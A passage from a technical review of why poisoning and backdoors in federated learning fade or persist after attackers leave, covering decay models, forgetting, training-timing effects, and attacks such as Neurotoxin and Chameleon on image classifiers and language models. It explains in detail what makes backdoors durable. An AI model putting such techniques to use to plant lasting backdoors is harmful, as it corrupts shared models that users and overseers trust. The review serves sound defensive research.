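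Wei and colleagues also found that poisoned updates stayed about equally large throughout training, while honest ones shrank towards zero. They call this one of the main reasons why late attacks do more damage, and it does not involve forgetting. If they are right, a late attack may displace the model further while it is under way, a possibility the simple model excludes by holding D constant. Some of the gap between their two attacks could then come from stronger poisoning rather than from fewer clean rounds afterwards.

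### How the model compares with measured decay

Attack success can fall faster than the displacement does. The success rate of Zhang and colleagues' baseline backdoor started near 100%, fell below 50% after 11 clean rounds, and had reached zero after 24. If it had lost the same fraction each round, it would still have been about 22% after 24 rounds. It fell faster probably because a word predictor outputs the attacker's word only while that word scores higher than every alternative. A modest loss of displacement can therefore end the backdoor's success completely.

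The surveillance backdoor of Kaur and colleagues departed from the model in the opposite direction, because its decay slowed over time. In the occasional attack that could change only 5% of the parameters, the success rate under FedAvg settled below 40% within 20 clean rounds and below 30% after 40. At a constant rate of decay, it should have fallen below 25% within about 13 more rounds and below 20% within about 28. But it took until round 250 to settle below 25%, and it never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. Some of the remaining success rate may be ordinary error, since even an unpoisoned model would mistake some crimes in dim light for normal activity. But it could also come from poisoning that honest training barely affects.

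Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, offer a mathematical reason to expect such a tail. They derive an approximate version of the clean-round rule for a whole network, in which the displacement δ has one entry for each parameter:

δ(t) ≈ average over clients of [(I − ηH) multiplied together over all local training steps] × δ(t−1)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. The matrix H describes the curvature of the honest clients' error, or how sharply the error's slope changes as the parameters move. With one parameter, H is a single number. For H = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and five steps per client, the displacement shrinks to 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, of its previous size, so c is about 0.05.

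In a network with many parameters, c depends on the direction of the displacement. Honest training quickly reverses a displacement in a direction where the error curves steeply. In a perfectly flat direction, H multiplied by the displacement is zero, so c is zero and honest training erases none of the displacement. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, Sun and colleagues found that this product was nearly zero when attacks were effective.

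A mixture of the two can produce a fast fall followed by a slow decline. Suppose half of the displacement lies in a direction where c is 0.2 and half in a direction where c is 0.005. About 46% of the displacement would remain after 20 clean rounds, and 30% after 100. Kaur and colleagues' curve has this general shape, but they did not measure curvature, so the match is only suggestive.

The image backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues faded and then returned without the attacker, which neither version of the simple model can easily explain. The researchers attribute this to the irregular shape of the error surface. Their attacker trained slowly to find a backdoored model close to the current global model, but most of the models immediately around the backdoored one lacked the backdoor. Honest updates first moved the global model out of the small region with the backdoor, and later training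 often brought it to another solution that contained it. The simple model does not allow such a return because it assumes that honest training always leads to one best solution.

### Contradiction and interference

When malicious clients flip labels, honest clients usually hold correctly labelled examples of the same class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Tolpegin and colleagues, each honest client had about 100 pictures of dogs, so a round with five honest clients trained the model on about 500 correctly labelled dog pictures, contradicting the poisoned data. This may help to explain why source-class recall could recover so much in a single round. "Forgetting" describes this only loosely, because the honest clients are training the model to correctly classify the same kind of images that the attacker had trained it to misclassify.

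Backdoors are different because honest clients' data usually include no examples with the trigger. In their image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues ensured this by giving the attacker every training picture with the chosen feature, such as a green car, so no honest client had a picture that could correct the false label. If the backdoor still fades, the cause is interference in the stricter sense, where honest clients change the shared weights to improve the main task and happen to damage the backdoor.

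McCloskey and Cohen had tested both situations. In their first experiment, the network learned sums that add one, then sums that add two. Almost all of the second set were new sums, and none contradicted the earlier answers, so the loss was interference. They modelled a later experiment on a memory test in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The new answers replaced the old ones, as correct labels replace flipped ones. People forgot the old pairs gradually, but the network again forgot abruptly.

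Honest data can also counteract a backdoor indirectly. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10. At round 3,000, they planted a backdoor that made the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds. They then removed different kinds of pictures from the data that honest clients used in later training.

The backdoor lasted much longer when ordinary pictures of cars were removed from training. Dai and Li argue that a network represents a car in front of a striped wall much like any other car, so training it to recognise cars also pulls its predictions for the poisoned pictures back towards the right label. The backdoor faded sooner when pictures of birds were removed, probably because training on correctly labelled birds had been reinforcing some of the features that the attacker had tied to the bird label. Removing any other kind of picture made very little difference.

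The small effect of the other pictures suggests that much of the fading came from a weaker form of contradiction, in which honest pictures resembled the poisoned ones but had a different label. The other pictures should have mattered more if backdoors faded merely because any further training disturbs shared weights. The test covered only one backdoor with seven poisoned training pictures, so the balance between these causes may differ in other settings. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why their green-car backdoor was less durable than their striped-wall one. They thought green cars were closer to the honest clients' data, which made honest updates more likely to overwrite the backdoor.

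*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) found that a model quickly lost what it had learned from backdoored data when the remaining clients continued training. But it warns against using backdoors as a general test of unlearning, which is the removal of particular training data's influence from a finished model, because such tests ignore how the data to be forgotten relate to the data that remain. By the same reasoning, the recovery time for one kind of poisoning is a poor guide to the recovery time for another.

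Clean training may have almost no effect on some backdoors. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed all malicious clients after round 400 of training on CIFAR-10. Two existing kinds of backdoor declined gradually, but the paper's own backdoor, designed to stay separate from the main task, kept a high success rate. In the displacement model, c was close to zero for that backdoor, and clean rounds alone could not be relied on to remove it.

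### Why a standard remedy did not preserve backdoors

If backdoors disappear through forgetting, a method that reduces forgetting might be expected to preserve them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had developed to let a network learn task B without losing task A. The method adds a penalty to the error that training on B tries to reduce:

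total error = error on B + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)², summed over all parameters i

Here θ_i is the current value of a parameter and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of training on A. F_i estimates how much the parameter matters for A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each parameter toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the parameters that matter most for A.

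Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Ordinary training on new tasks destroyed performance on old ones. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second task and retained the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the work with shuffled and rotated digits and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, though the network learns new tasks slightly less well.

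Yet Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the method "did not improve results" for their backdoors. This is only weak evidence against the forgetting explanation, because the method works by restraining whoever trains on the second task, and in clean rounds these are the honest clients, who train as usual. The attacker can add the penalty only to its own training, where it can limit damage to the main task but can't stop honest clients from changing the weights that the backdoor needs.

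### Direct measurements of forgetting in federated training

*FedKPer* (2026), a paper on federated learning for medicine, notes that researchers have rarely studied or measured forgetting in this setting. Most existing work is about training without an attacker, and it shows that forgetting can still happen when clients hold different kinds of data.

Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues (2024), in *Flashback*, measure it from one round to the next. Let A_t^c be the global model's accuracy on class c after round t, and let C be the number of classes. Their measure is

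F_t = −(1/C) Σ min(0, A_t^c − A_(t−1)^c), summed over all classes

F_t counts only losses in accuracy, so gains on other classes do not offset them. If accuracy on dogs falls by 20 percentage points in one round and accuracy on ships rises by 20, overall accuracy across ten equally common classes stays the same, but F_t is 2 points.

Aljahdali and colleagues found such losses both in clients' local training and in the averaging that followed. Averaging can lose an ability that the clients' models had kept, because two networks may store it in different weights. The single-weight example doesn't show this loss, because averaging has no effect of its own there.

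Two papers also observed this loss in local training. *Learning Critically* (2025) found that, in most rounds, models trained on clients' own data scored lower than the global model on a test set that covered all classes equally. *Avoid Forgetting by Preserving Global Knowledge Gradients in Federated Learning* (2025) trained a small network for 20 rounds and found that some clients' models moved far from the global model's boundaries between classes. These experiments support the premise that ordinary local training can overwrite what the global model has learned. But their clients held uneven data, and the effect would probably be weaker where every client holds all classes in similar numbers, as in the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues.

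The measurement closest to the timing question comes from Ojewale, Chis and colleagues (2026), in *FlashbackCL*, who studied clients whose data change over time. They divide training into phases and test the model on data from an earlier phase, first at the end of that phase and again k phases later:

TF(j, k) = accuracy on phase j's data at the end of phase j − accuracy on the same data at the end of phase j + k

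A positive result means the model has become worse at handling the earlier data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, their method reduced this decline by up to 68% compared with Flashback, the method Aljahdali and colleagues had proposed. When they tested their method's components separately, the most important was a store of old examples that each client mixed into its later training.

That result fits the account of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, in which a network forgets a task because later training lacks examples of it. When an attacker leaves, later training likewise lacks the poisoned examples. The result also suggests that some remedies for forgetting would preserve poisoning more than others. Honest clients that replay their own old data have no poisoned examples to replay. Flashback, however, also trains each client's model to imitate the current global model, which could preserve a backdoor.

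Ojewale and colleagues measured the loss of honest knowledge, but their approach would work just as well for poisoning. A researcher could treat each attack window as a phase and measure attack success rate instead of accuracy.

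## Why each clean round erases less near convergence

Late poisoning is harder to erase only if a clean round removes a smaller share of the poisoning later in training. The main evidence that this happens comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who planted a backdoor at several points in training.

### One backdoor planted at different rounds

Their model predicted the next word in Reddit posts, with each of about 83,000 Reddit users counted as a client. The backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In each test, one malicious client planted the backdoor in a single round, and the researchers tracked its success rate as training continued. Backdoors planted in very early rounds tended to disappear quickly, and those planted when the model was converging to last a long time.

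It isn't entirely clear when backdoors became durable. The paper refers to backdoors planted "after 1,000 rounds (90% of training time)", but the training run it plots lasted 10,000 rounds, so round 1,000 was only a tenth of the way through. The researchers probably meant the 90% of training that followed round 1,000, in which case backdoors became durable fairly early in the run. If they meant a point 90% of the way through, the change came at round 9,000.

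Every attack used the same backdoor and lasted one round, so the comparison is well matched, but it covers only one trigger sentence.

Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Technical Report*, ran a similar test on MNIST handwritten digits. One malicious client planted a pixel-pattern backdoor at round 11, 16 or 21. The model began to converge at about round 20. The table shows the average attack success rate (%) over the ten rounds after planting.

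| How the digits were distributed | Round 11 | Round 16 | Round 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common overall, moderately uneven between clients | 95.8 | 97.4 | 95.3 |
| Equally common overall, very uneven between clients | 52.9 | 61.3 | 68.4 |
| Some digits rarer overall, moderately uneven between clients | 15.5 | 57.7 | 64.4 |
| Some digits rarer overall, very uneven between clients | 48.7 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

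Planting the backdoor later worked better in three of the four settings and made no real difference in the fourth, where the backdoor did well at every round. But the results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points at round 11 in the last row.

A ten-round average also combines the backdoor's initial strength with how quickly it faded, and Liu and colleagues expect timing to affect both. Honest clients submit updates in the same round that the attacker plants the backdoor. Early in training, their updates are large and move the new global model away from the one the attacker wanted, so an early backdoor can start out weaker as well as fade faster.

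Their study also suggests that closeness to convergence matters more than the round number. They had some clients train beforehand on data that resembled the whole population's, which made the model converge faster. In the third setting, when a tenth of the clients did this, the average success rate of a backdoor planted at round 11 rose from 15.5% to 65.3%. At round 21, when the model was converging anyway, it rose only from 64.4% to 69.7%.

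*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) reports the same pattern for a backdoor split among several malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs, planting the backdoor before convergence lowered both its initial and later success. The paper's late attacks came at round 314 on CIFAR-10, round 154 on the traffic signs and round 2 on MNIST, so which round counts as "late" depends on how quickly the model learns the task.

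One experiment seems to contradict these results. *SPA* compared three malicious clients: one that attacked in rounds 2,000 to 2,010, one that attacked in rounds 2,090 to 2,100, and one that the server selected at random between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. Training continued to round 3,000. The backdoor remained highly effective in all three cases, with little difference between them.

However, both ten-round windows fall late in training. The model had already trained for 2,000 rounds before the first window, and it probably changed little in the 80 rounds between the two. A similar number of clean rounds followed each window, about 990 and 900. The backdoor was also designed to persist, so there was little fading to compare. The experiment shows that the exact timing of a late attack may not matter much, but it doesn't compare late attacks with early ones, made while the model is still learning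 quickly.

### How honest updates come to cancel

Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute their result to how much the model still has to learn from honest clients. Early in training, it has not yet learned patterns that nearly all clients share, such as common words or simple shapes in images. Every client's data therefore push many of the parameters in the same direction. Averaging preserves these shared changes, so the global model moves far in each round and the parameters that encode the backdoor are overwritten.

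Later in training, the model has already learned the patterns that clients share, so each client's update mostly reflects peculiarities of its own data, such as one person's favourite phrases. One client raises a parameter that another lowers, and the two changes largely cancel in the average. The global model then changes much less, even if each client still changes its own copy considerably, and this smaller change disturbs the backdoor less.

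A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose m clients send updates of length 1, and let s be the average cosine similarity between pairs of updates. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The length of the averaged update is then

length = √[(1 + (m − 1)s) / m]

With 100 clients, the average has length 1 if all updates point the same way, 0.71 if s is 0.5, 0.33 if s is 0.1, and 0.10 if s is zero. The global model could therefore slow down by a factor of ten even if each client's updates stayed the same size.

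Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, measured these similarities in training without an attack. In one task, the model learned to predict the next word in posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with each author as a client. With 50 clients a round, the updates were on average almost at right angles to each other. The length of the averaged update was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clients, as the formula predicts when s is close to zero, so quadrupling the number of clients halved the length.

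But in experiments that ran for 1,500 rounds, this square-root rule already worked well after a small number of them. If updates cancel almost completely from that early on, cancellation can explain why a backdoor from the very first rounds fades faster than later ones, but it does not so easily explain a gradual change over thousands of rounds.

Some evidence suggests that cancellation can also increase during training. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) tracked the size of updates while training small language models on The Pile, a varied collection of text. The averaged update shrank much faster than the individual clients' gradients, which give the direction and strength of each training step. The paper attributes this to the model adapting to differences between the clients' data, not to a falling learning rate.

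It did not find this gap when clients had similar data. Tolpegin and colleagues divided the images between clients at random in their label-flipping experiments, so increasing cancellation may have played only a small part there.

### Falling learning rates

Many training schedules also lower the learning rate as the model improves, so each client takes smaller steps. Smaller steps can slow the erasure of poisoning whether or not the clients' updates cancel. A falling learning rate probably does not explain why late backdoors lasted in the Reddit experiment, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues give a single learning rate for honest clients.

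Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, directly tested the effect of the honest clients' learning rate. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 rounds, ran an attack for 200 rounds and then trained for another 4,000. Raising the honest clients' initial learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the longest 50% lifespan they observed by 87% to 100% for four published attacks.

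For three of these attacks, the higher rate also made the backdoor much less successful during the attack, so its shorter lifespan may partly reflect a weaker start. The fourth attack, A3FL, which adapts its trigger to the global model, gives clearer evidence that the higher rate speeds up erasure. Its highest average success rate during the attack fell by only 4.3 percentage points, but its longest lifespan fell by 87%.

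Lachnit and Karame also found that the learning rate schedule in the original A3FL experiments had made the attack look more durable. It sharply lowered the honest clients' learning rate, to 0.002, just as the attack began. With a constant rate of 0.02, the attack's lifespan fell by up to 79%, though the model's ordinary accuracy also dropped by as much as 9.7%. Many studies begin their attacks near convergence, so if their schedules have also lowered the learning rate by then, some of the durability they report may come from the schedule.

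In their main experiments, they multiplied the honest learning rate by 0.999 after every round, which leaves about 37% of the initial rate after 1,000 rounds. In the displacement model, the share c that a clean round removes is roughly proportional to the learning rate when both are small. If c began at 5%, it would fall to about 1.8% after 1,000 rounds, and removing half of the displacement would take about 37 rounds instead of 14.

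More generally, the number of clean rounds needed to halve the displacement is

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − c)

If each clean round removes 10% of the remaining displacement, half is gone in about 7 rounds. If each removes 1%, this takes about 69 rounds. After 50 clean rounds, 0.5% of the original displacement would remain at the 10% rate and 60.5% at the 1% rate. These percentages are illustrative, because none of the experiments measured c directly.

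### Do smaller steps slow the attack too?

One objection is that whatever slows honest training near convergence should also slow the planting of poison. The lower server learning rate that Dao and colleagues tested does slow both, because it applies to honest and malicious updates alike.

Late poisoning can still last longer in this case. Suppose an early attack and a late attack each run for 50 rounds, and c is 10% during and after the early attack but 1% during and after the late one. Suppose also that permanent poisoning would eventually produce the same displacement, D, at either stage. The table gives the displacement from each attack as a percentage of D.

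| Attack | When the attack ends | After 10 clean rounds | After 50 clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, c = 10% | 99.5 | 34.7 | 0.5 |
| Late, c = 1% | 39.5 | 35.7 | 23.9 |

The early attack does much more damage at first, but the late one overtakes it after about ten clean rounds. The objection is therefore right about how quickly poisoning builds up, but slower build-up does not make the poisoning fade faster. If the period of clean training is short, though, slower build-up could leave the late attack doing less damage than the early one.

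Attackers may also avoid the slowdown, because a malicious client controls its own training and need not use the honest clients' learning rate. Lachnit and Karame give an example in which honest and malicious clients pull the model in opposite directions with equally strong gradients. Each group's influence then depends on its share of the clients multiplied by its learning rate. When a tenth of the clients are malicious and all use the same rate, honest clients outweigh malicious ones by nine to one. If only the honest clients cut their rate to a tenth of its previous value, the malicious clients slightly outweigh them. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a single round by model replacement avoids the slowdown even more completely, by magnifying the change before sending it.

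Malicious updates can remain large even without such adjustments. Wei and colleagues took the measurements described earlier on Fashion-MNIST, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round, and found that only the honest updates shrank towards zero. They attribute this to the model having seen few or no poisoned examples, so that it still had much to learn from them.

Clean rounds erase less near convergence because a classifier usually learns less from examples it already predicts well. Training reduces the model's loss, a measure of how badly its predictions match the labels in the training data. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the correction to the model's output for the given label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to that label. If a well-trained model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label of a picture correctly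 labelled as trousers, the correction is 0.01. If an attacker relabels the picture as a dress and the model assigns that label a probability of 0.01, the correction is 0.99, which is 99 times as large at the same learning rate.

That advantage is temporary. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), which studies language models that clients jointly train to follow instructions, divides the process of learning a backdoor into three phases. The part of the update that carries the backdoor grows quickly at first, peaks while the model is learning the backdoor fastest, and then shrinks towards zero. By then the model already gives the attacker's answer, so poisoned examples have a low loss and hardly change the model.

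The measurements by Wei and colleagues are therefore a good answer to the objection when an attack begins late and the poisoned examples are still new to the model. They are a weaker answer when an attack has run for a long time, because its updates should also shrink once the model has learned the poison. If honest clients then erase some of the poison, the loss on poisoned examples rises again, and so should the size of any further malicious updates.

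### When honest updates stop cancelling

A high loss can also speed up repair. Suppose a parameter's best value is 0.4 for one honest client's data and 0.6 for another's, and each client moves the parameter a tenth of the way to its own best value every round. At 0.5, one client lowers the parameter by 0.01 and the other raises it by 0.01, so the average doesn't move. If an attacker pushes the parameter to 0.9, the first client lowers it by 0.05 and the second by 0.03, so the average falls by 0.04. Their updates no longer cancel, and one clean round removes a tenth of the displacement, the same fraction it would have removed early in training.

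So small honest updates before a late attack do not guarantee slow repair after it. If the attack damages something that honest clients' data can correct, those clients will all push the model back in the same direction. This may explain why the effect of flipped labels, which honest data contradict directly, faded so quickly even in the late attacks of Tolpegin and colleagues.

A backdoor may not raise honest clients' loss at all. If so, they erase it mainly as a side effect of training on other examples, and this effect shrinks when their updates cancel out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' explanation is therefore more convincing for backdoors than for flipped labels. A lower learning rate for honest clients, however, should slow the repair of both.

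## Why some backdoors survive long clean training

Timing can't fully explain how long a backdoor lasts, because backdoors planted in the same rounds can last for very different periods. Dai and Li attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier for 230 rounds, starting at round 1,800. In one test the model learned to label cars in front of striped walls as birds, and in another, cars with racing stripes. With the best of three existing attack methods, the striped-wall backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy for 283 clean rounds and the racing-stripe backdoor for only 70. Dai and Li's own method extended these lifespans to 1,106 and 264 rounds, but the striped-wall backdoor still lasted about four times as long.

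They attribute the gap to how consistent the trigger looks. Racing stripes vary in colour and position from car to car, while the striped walls look much alike, so the model can learn the walls as a single feature. A backdoor's survival also depends on how often honest clients' data contains anything like the trigger.

### Rare triggers and common ones

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiments, backdoors tended to fade sooner if they had a common opening, such as "like driving", or an uncommon final word, such as "Jeep". Even the "like driving Jeep" backdoor, which had both, remained effective for more than 20 rounds after a single poisoned round. Backdoors with an unusual opening followed by a common word worked best.

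The model's structure suggests why. It stored a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary, and these embeddings made up 94% of its parameters. An honest client changes only the embeddings of words that appear in its own posts. If one client in 20 uses a word, the chance that at least one of the 100 clients in a round changes that word's embedding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If only one client in 1,000 uses the word, the chance is about 10%, and averaging then dilutes that one client's change.

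A rare trigger is not completely protected, since every client still changes the remaining 6% of the parameters (about 600,000). Bagdasaryan and colleagues also offer the explanation as a hypothesis, though they did measure how far the model had to move to learn versions of the "pasta from Astoria is delicious" backdoor. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" halved the distance, from 53.3 to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. This distance measures how hard a backdoor is to plant, not how long it lasts, but backdoors with rare triggers and common answers were both easier to plant and longer-lasting.

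For images, the amount of contradicting data seems to have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that relabelled ordinary pictures of one class as another, so honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of the same kind. With the ordinary attack method, the backdoor lasted 116 clean rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100. The two datasets are the same size, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, so honest clients had only a tenth as many pictures of the attacked class to correct the error.

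Both attacks began at round 1,800, before either model had converged. The CIFAR-100 model's ordinary accuracy was 40% when the attack began, 47% when it ended and 53% when the backdoor fell below the threshold. Evidently, a backdoor can survive hundreds of rounds while the model is still improving, if few honest examples affect it.

### Weights that honest clients seldom change

A backdoor with a common trigger can also last if it depends on weights that honest training changes little. Zhang and colleagues based their method, Neurotoxin, on the observation that a small share of the weights accounts for most of the change in each averaged honest update. The malicious client avoids those weights and places the backdoor in the others. In the earlier single-weight example, this lowers the chance that an honest client will reverse the attacker's change in any given round.

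They tested the method on a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, with three sets of trigger sentences. The table shows how many clean rounds the backdoor survived after attacks of two lengths. The shorter attack ran for 40 rounds, the fewest they tried.

| Subject of the trigger sentences | Ordinary, 40 poisoned rounds | Neurotoxin, 40 poisoned rounds | Ordinary, 100 poisoned rounds | Neurotoxin, 100 poisoned rounds |
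|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of certain nationalities | 11 | 67 | 55 | 235 |
| People of certain skin colours | 17 | 70 | 108 | 173 |
| Roads in certain places | 18 | 54 | 159 | 173 |

The first row contains the well-known result that the ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 67. Neurotoxin's advantage was smaller after the longer attack, and it almost disappeared for the sentences about roads. Those sentences were the least common in the data, so honest clients probably disturbed the ordinary backdoor less.

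Shortening the trigger had the opposite effect. After 80 poisoned rounds, an ordinary backdoor with a three-word trigger lasted 78 rounds, but one that responded to a single common word lasted 32. With Neurotoxin, the two backdoors lasted 123 and 122 rounds. The 11-round lifespan in the table followed 40 poisoned rounds, so the 11 and the 32 aren't directly comparable.

A backdoor fades sooner than an ordinary one if the malicious client avoids too many weights. When the client avoided 45% of them, the three backdoors lasted only 6, 1 and 16 rounds, compared with 44, 78 and 124 for ordinary backdoors after attacks of the same length. A backdoor apparently needs some of the weights that the main task also uses.

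The effect of random noise also supports the proposed mechanism. When the server added a little noise to every weight, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, while Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. The noise made less difference to the ordinary backdoor because honest training was already disturbing its weights, whereas Neurotoxin's weights had been largely undisturbed.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the curvature of the model's error on the poisoned data, to find out how easily small changes to the weights would damage each backdoor. Unlike the curvature of the honest clients' error, which Sun and colleagues used, this curvature determines how much a given movement harms the backdoor. If λ is the curvature in the steepest direction and x is the distance the model moves that way, then

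increase in error on the poisoned data ≈ ½λx²

On CIFAR-10, λ was 899 for the ordinary backdoor and 210 for Neurotoxin's, so the model with Neurotoxin's backdoor could move about twice as far in that direction for the same rise in error. Total curvature over all directions fell from 2,331 to 668, and the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 rounds to 405. In a tweet classifier, total curvature fell from 0.097 to 0.027 and lifespan rose from 278 rounds to 416. These measurements fit the explanation, but two comparisons can't show that lower curvature caused the longer lifespans.

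Neurotoxin does not always make a backdoor last longer. Dai and Li tested it on CIFAR-100 with a backdoor that made the model label bicycles against black backgrounds as castles. The backdoor lasted 112 rounds with Neurotoxin, compared with 133 with the ordinary method.

### When honest data reinforce a backdoor

A backdoor can last by avoiding honest clients' changes to the model, or because their training reinforces it. When Dai and Li removed different kinds of pictures from the clients' data, the results suggested that ordinary bird pictures reinforced the backdoor. Their attack, Chameleon, strengthens this effect and weakens the opposing effect of ordinary car pictures. The malicious client first trains its model to represent the poisoned pictures as more like birds and less like other cars, and then trains it to assign labels. Honest clients that later train on ordinary bird pictures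 help to maintain the features the backdoor depends on.

The bicycle backdoor lasted 661 rounds with Chameleon, compared with 229 for the best of the three older methods. But Chameleon's advantage varied with how the data were divided among clients. When the division was moderately more uneven, the backdoor's lifespan fell to 261 rounds with Chameleon and rose to 230 with Neurotoxin. When it was more uneven still, the lifespans were 393 and 214 rounds, respectively. A ranking of attacks from one division of the data may therefore not hold for another.

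The training rule also affected how long backdoors lasted. Under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the global model, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 1,522 rounds instead of 661, and Neurotoxin's lasted 472 instead of 112. In the two more uneven settings, Chameleon lasted longer under FedProx in both and Neurotoxin in only one. FedProx may often have made backdoors last longer because it restrains the honest clients too, unlike the elastic weight consolidation that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried.

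### Backdoors that last for 900 rounds or more

Three attacks from 2025 appear to last much longer than most earlier ones. *SPA* gives a figure of 1,000 rounds in its introduction, although the experiment described earlier followed the backdoor for only about 900 clean rounds. In *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a single malicious client could take part only in the first 50 rounds. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% until round 2,000 under several ways of combining updates, and under one stricter rule it remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, the backdoor from the EDBA attack held steady for more than 1,000 rounds after the malicious clients left at round 400.

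Papers disagree about why some backdoors persist. *SPA* argues that ordinary backdoors fade because the model represents triggered inputs separately from normal ones, so its attack makes triggered inputs resemble normal examples of the target class. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* argues that backdoors fade because they are too closely tied to the main task, so its attack separates the two. Both backdoors lasted, which suggests that neither explanation is complete.

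All three attacks adjust the trigger to the model instead of using a fixed pattern. So does A3FL, whose persistence was comparable to SPA's in the same experiment. This makes a backdoor's lifespan harder to measure, because a well-chosen change to an image can fool a classifier that nobody has poisoned. SPA searches the global model for such weaknesses, and this search raised its success rate at the end of training from 68% to 94%. Qin and colleagues similarly chose a trigger that worked on several versions of the model that the attacker had trained on clean data.

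Some of the measured success may therefore come from a weakness that existed before the attack. Clean rounds would not necessarily remove it, since honest clients have no examples that expose it. Testing the same trigger on an unpoisoned model is especially important for this reason. If that model also made the attacker's chosen mistake 60% of the time, a success rate of 90% after 1,000 clean rounds would show much less persistence than it seems to.

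### Do these cases contradict the rule about early poisoning?

The claim that early poisoning washes out is about how much the model still has to learn, which round numbers measure poorly. An attack that ends at round 50 can therefore still work at round 2,000 without contradicting that claim.

| Attack | When malicious clients could take part | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| SPA | Rounds 2,000 to 2,100 | Already trained for 2,000 rounds |
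| DOPA | First 50 rounds | Already trained before round 1 |
| EDBA | First 400 rounds | Probably well trained by round 400 |

Qin and colleagues started with a clean, already trained model, so their first 50 rounds were early in the experiment but not in the model's training. With 10 of the 100 clients selected each round, the one malicious client would take part about five times on average in those rounds. The backdoor's persistence after so few poisoned updates is striking, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a backdoor planted while the model was still learning basic shapes.

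EDBA is harder to classify because some of its poisoned updates could have arrived very early, but the attack continued until round 400. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were divided among 200 clients, so each held 250 on average. Ten clients took part in each round and made 12 passes through their data, which comes to 30,000 images a round, counting repeats. Over 400 rounds, that equals 240 passes through the whole dataset. Even if the model started from random weights, it was probably near convergence when the last poisoned updates arrived. The experiment can't show whether the earliest updates would have lasted on their own.

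The surveillance backdoor of Kaur and colleagues is another possible exception. The attack began at round 50 of 1,000, and the occasional version stayed above 25% for an average of 336 clean rounds under FedAvg. But a pretrained network had converted each video into 1,024 numbers describing its content, so the clients only had to learn to classify those numbers. All four clients also trained in every round, so the model may have had little left to learn by round 50.

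None of these attacks took place entirely while a model was learning its task from scratch, so they do not refute the rule. But they show that an attack in the first rounds of a federated project can last if the project starts from a trained model. Using one of these attacks on an untrained model would test the rule directly.

### Language models

Projects that adapt large language models usually start from a trained model, so even their first rounds may resemble late ones. Zhang and colleagues provide some early evidence from an attack on GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, that began in round 0. The model had evidently learned most of the task beforehand, because its word-prediction accuracy was already 28.7% in that round and later rose only to about 30.6%. After the attack, its backdoor success rate stayed much higher than that of the smaller LSTM word predictor.

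Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. But GPT-2 differed from the LSTM in design as well as size, and the earlier training may also have contributed. In an image experiment by Dai and Li, backdoors faded sooner from the larger network. An ordinary backdoor stayed above 40% for 215 rounds in an 18-layer network but for only 13 in a 34-layer one. The time fell from 221 rounds to 7 for Neurotoxin and from 1,120 to 567 for Chameleon.

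Backdoors can last for very different lengths of time even in models of the same kind. Dao and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on Reddit posts for 200 rounds, starting at round 5,001. The backdoor's success rate was still above 95% after 200 clean rounds, and it fell by less than one percentage point in the last 50. Zhang and colleagues also attacked an LSTM trained on Reddit posts, but the success rate of their ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 clean rounds. Dao and colleagues attacked later and for five times as long. They also used model replacement, whereas the server in the other experiment limited the size of each update. Any of these differences could have made their backdoor last longer.

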